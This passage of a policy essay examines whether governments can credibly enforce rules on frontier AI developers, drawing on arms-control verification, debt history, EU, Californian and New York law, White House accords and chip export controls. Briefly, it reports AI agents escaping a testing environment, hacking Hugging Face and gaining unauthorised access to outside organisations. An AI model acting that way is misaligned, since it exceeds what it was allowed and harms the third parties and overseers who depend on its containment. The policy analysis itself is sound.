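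The government's own lawyers also decide, at least initially, what the law allows. The telephone records programme ran for years on a secret interpretation of the word "relevant" that an appeals court later rejected. There is even less law to interpret on weapons, because no American statute bans fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon's directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force is a policy that it can rewrite.

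OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allowed use for all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and policies. Critics pointed out that existing law lets agencies buy Americans' data. Within days, Altman announced an amendment barring the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The amendment is much better than "lawful use" alone, though the word "deliberate" may still allow the kind of incidental collection that swept up many Americans' messages under Section 702. It also weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, because the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that the law did not impose.

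In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and Anthropic's own terms had a similar weakness. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argued that people's privacy should not depend on the choices of a few companies when Congress could protect it by law. The events of 27 February support this argument, because the government could replace a company within hours of its refusal. A ban on buying Americans' data without a warrant would bind agencies whichever company's model they used. Agencies might still break the ban, as the FBI broke existing rules when it searched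 Section 702 data with unapproved tools, but a court can find a violation only if a rule exists.

### The national security gap in AI law

Laws written for AI often exempt military uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. A legal reason for this exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

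The exemption no longer applies if a police force or a hospital later uses a military system for civilian purposes. A developer that sells a general model to the public also keeps its duties for that model, even if an army buys it too. But a system built on a version made specially for a defence ministry, as Claude Gov was for American agencies, could fall outside the Act if it were used only for military purposes.

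Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities protecting their national security. The White House's 2025 guidance on how federal agencies should manage their own AI does not cover national security systems.

These exemptions support the narrower version of the sceptics' argument, that regulation is weakest where the state wants what the developer sells. Legislators left the military out from the start, so this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or capturing a regulator. European governments could close much of the gap with national laws, since the AI Act leaves them free to regulate their own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

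## What makes a promise to regulate believable

A developer deciding whether to obey a safety rule has to guess whether officials will enforce it later, when doing so may mean losing a supplier they depend on. The public has to guess whether officials will stay within the limits on their own powers. Both guesses involve what political scientists call the commitment problem. A ruler strong enough to enforce a rule is also strong enough to break it, so people have little reason to believe the ruler's promises unless somebody else can punish a breach.

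### Lending to a king

The classic example of a promise that is hard to believe is a king's promise to repay a loan, because no court can make him keep it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that he can reassure lenders by building a reputation for paying or by accepting rules that do not let him default.

A king's reputation for repaying protects lenders only while he cares enough about the future. Suppose he owes £100,000, and repaying would let him keep borrowing on terms worth £20,000 a year to him. If he discounts future money at 10 percent a year, those terms are worth £200,000 today, so he repays. If he is losing a war and may not be king next year, he might discount at 30 percent. The same terms are then worth only about £67,000, so he defaults.

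England's Stuart kings often broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt. Judges offered lenders little protection, because the king could dismiss judges.

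In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took a permanent share in government. Parliament controlled new taxes and gained the right to audit spending, and the Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which belonged to the government's lenders. If the government stopped paying the Bank, it would have trouble borrowing more.

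North and Weingast write that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty than those of the Crown". But the king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Parliament's side had also removed two kings in forty years, so William had reason to take its objections seriously.

The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government to repay.

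Other historians dispute the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. The rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. These findings make it hard to attribute the 3 percent loans to the events of 1688.

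The growth in tax revenue is better evidence. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that the decisive change was Parliament's habit of granting taxes for short periods. He calculates that the share of the Crown's income that Parliament could threaten to end rose from 7 percent under James II to 69 percent under William and Mary. Parliament then felt safe granting more, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their average between 1665 and 1685.

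Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that giving more people a veto does not protect lenders if everyone with a veto would gain from a default. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. In France, one proponent of limited government in 1715 wanted it precisely to make default easier. English lenders were safer because they belonged to the Whig party's coalition, which voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, dates the secure period only from 1715, when the Whigs began a long spell in power.

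The English lenders did not need the king to be virtuous as long as they had allies who could punish him for defaulting. So a state's record of misconduct does not by itself make its promises worthless. Sceptics would also have to show that nobody could punish the state for breaking them.

The comparison with AI is less encouraging. Lenders were rich and had friends in Parliament, whereas most people whom an unsafe model might harm don't know it yet and aren't organised. In AI policy, the developers are the ones who resemble the lenders. The English reforms also worked by restraining the king, while AI rules often require officials to act. A president needs Congress to repeal a law but can often leave it unenforced by doing nothing. Vetoes can't prevent inaction, so outsiders must be able to find out about it and force a response.

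### The Biological Weapons Convention

Arms treaties are a hard test of promises, because each government controls the territory where it might cheat and no world police force can search it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's first draft provided for on-site checks, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 written testimony to Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

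Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some nominally civilian. Several plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war seemed likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

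In 1979, a deadly anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West got firm inside evidence only in October 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. He was the first major defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme (CISSM, 2013).

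Exposure did not end the programme quickly. American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found from Politburo documents that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the weapons while denying their existence to foreign leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to close the programme, but kept the officials who had run it. Russia agreed that September to admit outsiders to its military laboratories, then let the negotiations over access collapse. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

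Almost everything outsiders know about the programme comes from its former staff. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, notes that the official records remain secret and that Russian officials under Vladimir Putin again claim the work was purely defensive. Some people fear that governments would secretly break an AI agreement, as the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on an enormous scale.

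### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each country send inspectors to the other. According to International Information Programs, a US State Department office, American teams made 115 inspections in the first 90 days. The United States also kept inspectors permanently at a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union did the same at one in Magna, Utah. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty limited short-notice inspections to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

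Within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The American representative on the treaty's commission, quoted by the Acronym Institute, described the inspections as a system of "unparalleled intrusiveness".

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, although satellite monitoring continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned missile, the 9M729, a few years later. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed longer flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from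 a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States noticed suspicious Russian missile activity as early as 2008 and in 2014 formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia denied that its missile had a banned range and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its launchers in Romania. In January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that those launchers could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

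Inspections probably did a lot to make the INF Treaty work, but the treaty also differed from the Biological Weapons Convention in other ways. A missile and its launcher are hard to confuse with civilian goods, whereas a tank for growing anthrax can also grow a vaccine. Both governments wanted the INF deal in 1987, while Soviet leaders had no intention of giving up their biological weapons in 1972. The end of inspections may not explain Russia's later cheating on the INF Treaty, because inspectors visited designated sites and might have missed a missile that looked much like a legal one.

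The INF Treaty worked best when it covered large objects that inspectors could reach and each side had a strong motive to check on the other. After the inspections ended, the United States still had that motive, so it kept watching and caught Russia violating the treaty. But it could not make Russia comply, and withdrawing from the treaty as punishment also freed Russia to build the missiles openly.

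### What inspectors could see of AI training

A large AI training run meets the first of these conditions fairly well. A site with 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, needs roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. It also needs cooling equipment, construction workers and suppliers, all of which leave traces.

Satellites can find big data centres but can't tell which ones train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead. This is already partly possible, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Most of the other 4.5 million are probably in ordinary use, but a hidden site of 100,000 chips would need only about 2 percent of them. The same paper concludes that such a site would be difficult but not impossible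 to conceal.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could secretly train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since trucks could deliver the equipment and people could come and go without raising suspicion.

Chips could also report their own location. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that owners could decline the necessary software update, and that a government could probably defeat the security of today's chips if it tried.

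It is simpler to check a site that a developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to stop people moving or tampering with chips, and checking building plans to rule out hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could start physical inspections now, although these take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which are designed to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

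Inspectors who find the chips still have to learn how the developer is using them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training. An inspector could pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. A developer that had lied about the training would risk a mismatch. The method depends on chips that the developer cannot tamper with, so it remains unproven against a state determined to cheat.

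Software improvements make limits on computing harder to enforce. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train this year would take about 17,000 next year and fewer than 3,000 the year after, so a limit that covers only giant sites would soon miss it. Developers are also getting better at spreading training across many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies as a challenge for inspections.

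Research is less visible still, because a better algorithm can fit in a short file or in somebody's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research, but describes AI research as harder to detect than past weapons programmes. It identifies chips and data centres as the only input with a notable physical footprint. Limits on AI research therefore look harder to verify than limits on large training runs, much as the Biological Weapons Convention has been harder to verify than the INF Treaty was.

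Secret government projects are the hardest case. A government can hide a data centre on a military base, and its own inspectors may have orders to stay away. Foreign intelligence agencies would then be the main check, as they were with the 9M729 missile. The United States let Soviet and later Russian inspectors watch a missile plant in Utah for 13 years, so it might also admit Chinese inspectors to sensitive sites.

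Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates AI as less favourable than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are one author's judgements, but the difficulties with software and research support them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a problem that missile inspectors did not face, which is that highly capable AI might help cheaters defeat the checks. A reasonable conclusion is that governments could police the largest training runs today with moderate confidence, but this confidence will fall unless verification improves as fast as the models.

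### Giving the watchers more power

Checking on AI developers means giving governments monitoring powers that some of them have misused. The FBI, for example, has searched Section 702 data without approval, so a person could reasonably refuse to give the same government access to the computers on which millions of people discuss their health, money and politics.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it would cover far fewer people than Section 702 surveillance, which has hundreds of thousands of targets, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Counting the chips in a building also doesn't reveal anyone's private messages.

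Inspection methods can also limit what the inspector learns. Under a scheme like Shavit's, the repeated calculation could run on a sealed machine that both sides had checked, and the inspector would receive only a yes or no. This protects developers better than a legal ban on misusing data, because an agency cannot misuse data it never received. The INF Treaty limited how many visits inspectors could make each year and where they could go. A law on AI could similarly name the sites inspectors may visit, forbid them to share findings with the police or intelligence agencies, and let developers challenge a demand in open court.

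The reply is convincing for large training runs but gets weaker as monitoring spreads. If models need fewer chips each year, officials will want to watch more sites, including smaller ones, some of them at universities and ordinary businesses. The data centres that train models can also run them for customers, so an inspector checking how people use a model might see private conversations.

Some proposals would already have governments monitor much more than a few buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have them interview people across the industry, from researchers to air-conditioning technicians, and watch chip repair shops for black-market trading. Limits on research could require officials to examine what scientists write and say to each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sensibly treats the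 loss of privacy as a drawback when it ranks its methods, but someone would still have to decide how much privacy to give up.

Governments can justify inspecting a few giant data centres without justifying the surveillance of researchers. The case for the inspections would be stronger if an agency separate from the intelligence services carried them out, since those services have other uses for whatever they find.

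### Whistleblowers

Pasechnik gave Western governments information they could not get from satellites, and Snowden did much the same for the American public. Insiders are especially useful for checking on AI because they can report secret research, which leaves little for inspectors to photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes could still work even if developers split training among small sites.

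*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, because countries would sign such a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Relying on this would be risky, since the Soviet Union had dozens of facilities working on biological weapons and the first major defector still took fourteen years to appear. AI researchers in democracies can speak out at much less risk than Soviet scientists could, but those on classified projects could still go to prison.

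Companies can also use money to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A law could make such agreements unenforceable and protect employees who report dangers that break no rule, since much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

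Paying whistleblowers also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases that rely on their information. A similar reward could suit AI, where an employee who reports wrongdoing may give up a fortune in shares. But a report achieves little if it goes only to an agency that would rather ignore it, so whistleblowers also need a safe way to reach legislators or a court.

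### Lawsuits and overlapping regulators

Private lawsuits can partly make up for officials who do nothing, because an injured person doesn't need a prosecutor's permission to sue. Under the False Claims Act, private individuals can even sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered. If a developer lied to the Pentagon about its safety tests, one of its own engineers might bring such a suit. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the government can usually have these cases dismissed, even if the person who brought them objects.

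Some laws also let people sue the regulator. Massachusetts and other states sued the Environmental Protection Agency for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to justify its refusal on grounds the law allowed. An AI law could give states or citizens a similar right when an agency misses a deadline or ignores a required inspection.

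Lawsuits over secret practices can fail for lack of proof, as several challenges to NSA surveillance did. Lawsuits against an agency work better when the law requires it to take a specific action by a set date than when the law lets officials use their judgment.

Having several regulators makes it less likely that a violation goes unpunished because one of them is unwilling to act. Suppose each of three regulators has a 30 percent chance of penalising a violation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

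1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

which is more than double the chance with one regulator. If all three follow the same president's wishes, however, the chance is still about 30 percent.

As with Stasavage's point about vetoes, having several bodies offers little protection if they share the same interests. The Volkswagen and Boeing cases suggest that regulators outside a company's home country may act sooner because they depend less on the company. Weingast (1995) likewise argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism, the division of power between national and local governments, was critical to protecting markets in England and the United States from a state that might otherwise confiscate wealth.

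Overlap between regulators can subject companies to contradictory demands, and small developers can least afford the lawyers to sort them out. It can also make the monitoring problem worse, because each additional agency with access to a developer's computers could misuse that access. Governments could reduce both problems by having one body collect the technical evidence and letting several others act on it. But the others would then depend on that body to investigate properly, so they would need the right to order their own checks.

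## How the rules on AI developers measure up at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act is the only AI law in force in Europe or the United States that lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market. California's law mainly makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's similar law starts in January 2027, and the White House relies largely on promises. The table compares these regimes on five points that mattered in the earlier cases of Boeing, Volkswagen and the NSA.

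| | Who checks | What they may see | What they can stop | Maximum fine | Who can act if the enforcer won't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, models and source code | Sale of a model in the EU | 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outsiders can complain but not impose penalties |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office and attorney general | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Nothing | $1 million per violation | Some employees, if punished for reporting dangers |
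| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
| White House Accord | The company's own staff, board and hired auditor | Whatever the company shows the auditor | Nothing | None | Nobody |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

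The Commission could not investigate or fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can first demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to fix a problem or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model. If the company offers a remedy along the way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

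Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information or refusing access at 1 percent of revenue. But according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the 3 percent maximum applies to withheld information too. The difference matters because a company with a serious breach to hide would prefer a 1 percent fine for withholding information to a 3 percent fine for the breach.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says they went to more than 30 recipients. Some of the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model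 had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These requests are the only publicly known enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or ordered any company to withdraw a model.

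Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market, so the Commission may have no authority over some laboratory accidents.

The Commission has at least threatened to use its strongest power. In September a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU also depends less on these developers' success than the United States does. But it relies heavily on American software, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil 2026) notes that President Trump resents its fines on American companies. Even so, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies the week before that article appeared.

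Staffing may limit the AI Office more than politics does. McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that it have at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing a developer has used.

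Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. A frontier model could be obsolete before a two-year case ends.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened some parts of the AI Act and strengthened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they delay the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until 2027 and 2028. The amendments kept the August start date for enforcement against model developers. They also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That spares developers contradictory demands from 27 countries, but leaves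 no national regulator to step in if the AI Office is unwilling to act. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but neither a complaint nor a whistleblower's report can force it to open a case.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which few other rules cover.

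The law penalises a developer for breaking its own plan, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising as little as possible. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an agent hacks a company without hurting anyone, the developer may therefore not have to report it.

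Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and no such case appears to be public. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety plan when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. The group cannot sue under SB 53, even if the attorney general does nothing about such a complaint.

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The act has not taken effect, so nobody can have broken it yet.

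Congress could override both state laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can only direct the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's policy database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it. An override without a federal replacement would remove the main American laws written specifically for frontier developers.

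### The fines compared with Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so the company took in about $7.7 million an hour. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is therefore worth

$1 million ÷ $7.7 million per hour ≈ 0.13 hours

or about eight minutes of revenue. Even if California caught every violation, a fine that size would deter only violations that gained the company less than $1 million.

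The EU's percentage fine is far larger, but it depends on revenue in the financial year before the decision. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, its annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. Its revenue a year earlier was only $1.4 billion a quarter. At that rate, its 2025 revenue would be $5.6 billion, and the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $170 million.

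The maximum fine will rise sharply in January. The growth rates Fortune reported imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
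| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| AI Act, imposed in 2026 | about $170 million | 22 hours |
| AI Act, imposed in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

A $1.5 billion fine could deter a developer from skipping safety tests. Suppose the tests would delay a model by a month and cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $570 million. The fine would deter Anthropic from skipping them if the chance of having to pay it was above 38 percent. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so a large fine would hurt more than its share of revenue suggests.

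Losing access to the European market for a year would cost a developer more in sales than the largest possible fine if European customers supply more than 3 percent of its revenue, as they probably do for every large American developer.

### Voluntary promises to the White House

In early June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a process for vetting the most advanced models for national security risks up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. But that month's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the government could block a model anyway, so refusing to take part may have looked unwise.

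Outsiders have struggled to judge this vetting. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish the framework behind it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that government reviews of frontier models need public oversight.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

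The accord set no deadlines until 3 December. Reuters reported that each company had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards for controls, including those to stop models getting into computer systems unexpectedly, are due by 31 January. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

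Under this arrangement, each company hires its own auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the regulator tried assigning and paying the auditors itself. The White House wouldn't need a new law to ask for the same change, but a company could refuse.

The accord also gives outsiders little reason to trust the government's side. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees it. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo calling the company a security risk. Both men represent agencies that want to use the models the accord is meant to keep safe.

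### What the company pauses show

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safety. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

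A developer could no longer credibly tell a regulator that stopping is technically impossible. The pauses also show that leading companies can survive short interruptions, even while competing for business.

The companies' voluntary pauses don't show that a government can order a halt. Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, and no regulator checked that it did what it had promised. A forced pause might last much longer and apply to a company that thought its rivals were still training. The June order against Anthropic is better evidence of government power, but it concerned access to finished models. No American law yet gives a regulator clear authority to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

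### Three bills in Congress

Congress has produced many AI bills but passed none that regulates frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use outside evaluators, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

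The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Neither the EU's limits on sales nor the White House vetting ensures this. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let officials ban fully automated AI research.

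Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. That could help when officials won't act, because an injured company could seek compensation itself. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so state attorneys general could still act.

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which has conflicting interests. It promotes American exports, and in June it lifted the order against Fable 5. The regulator would answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, much as he removed members of the surveillance oversight board.

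A power to block models can be weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's draft bill includes such a power, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts one company essential to frontier AI. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train their models, and since October 2022 the Commerce Department has banned it from selling its most advanced ones to China without a licence. Civil fines can reach twice the value of an illegal sale, so they grow with the size of the offence, unlike fines under SB 53. Serious offenders can also go to prison.

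Nvidia responded to the ban by designing slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 they also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. This is considerable evidence that the government had the power to enforce its rules and the will to do so even against one of the world's most valuable companies.

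The government then relaxed its restrictions. It agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said the company could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. Taking a share of sales gives the government a reason to want more of them, as offshore oil revenue did for the Minerals Management Service.

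Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others, but not the company itself, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

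Nvidia has faced more questions from Congress than from prosecutors. At hearings in December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known of any chips being diverted to China through Megaspeed, a customer. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". According to PBS News, Huang testified that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

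The controls have therefore worked much better against Nvidia's open sales than against buyers who lie about where the chips are going. Nvidia hasn't been charged, but that doesn't show that officials protected it, since a supplier commits a crime only if it knows enough about the diversion. Officials could require Nvidia to know more, for example by making its chips report their location. That would show whether smuggling continues because officials can't detect it or because nobody with influence wants to lose the sales.

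### How governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper tests a demanding form of regulation, in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and inspect one another.

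Barnett lists 15 ways in which this could become harder or impossible, in four groups:

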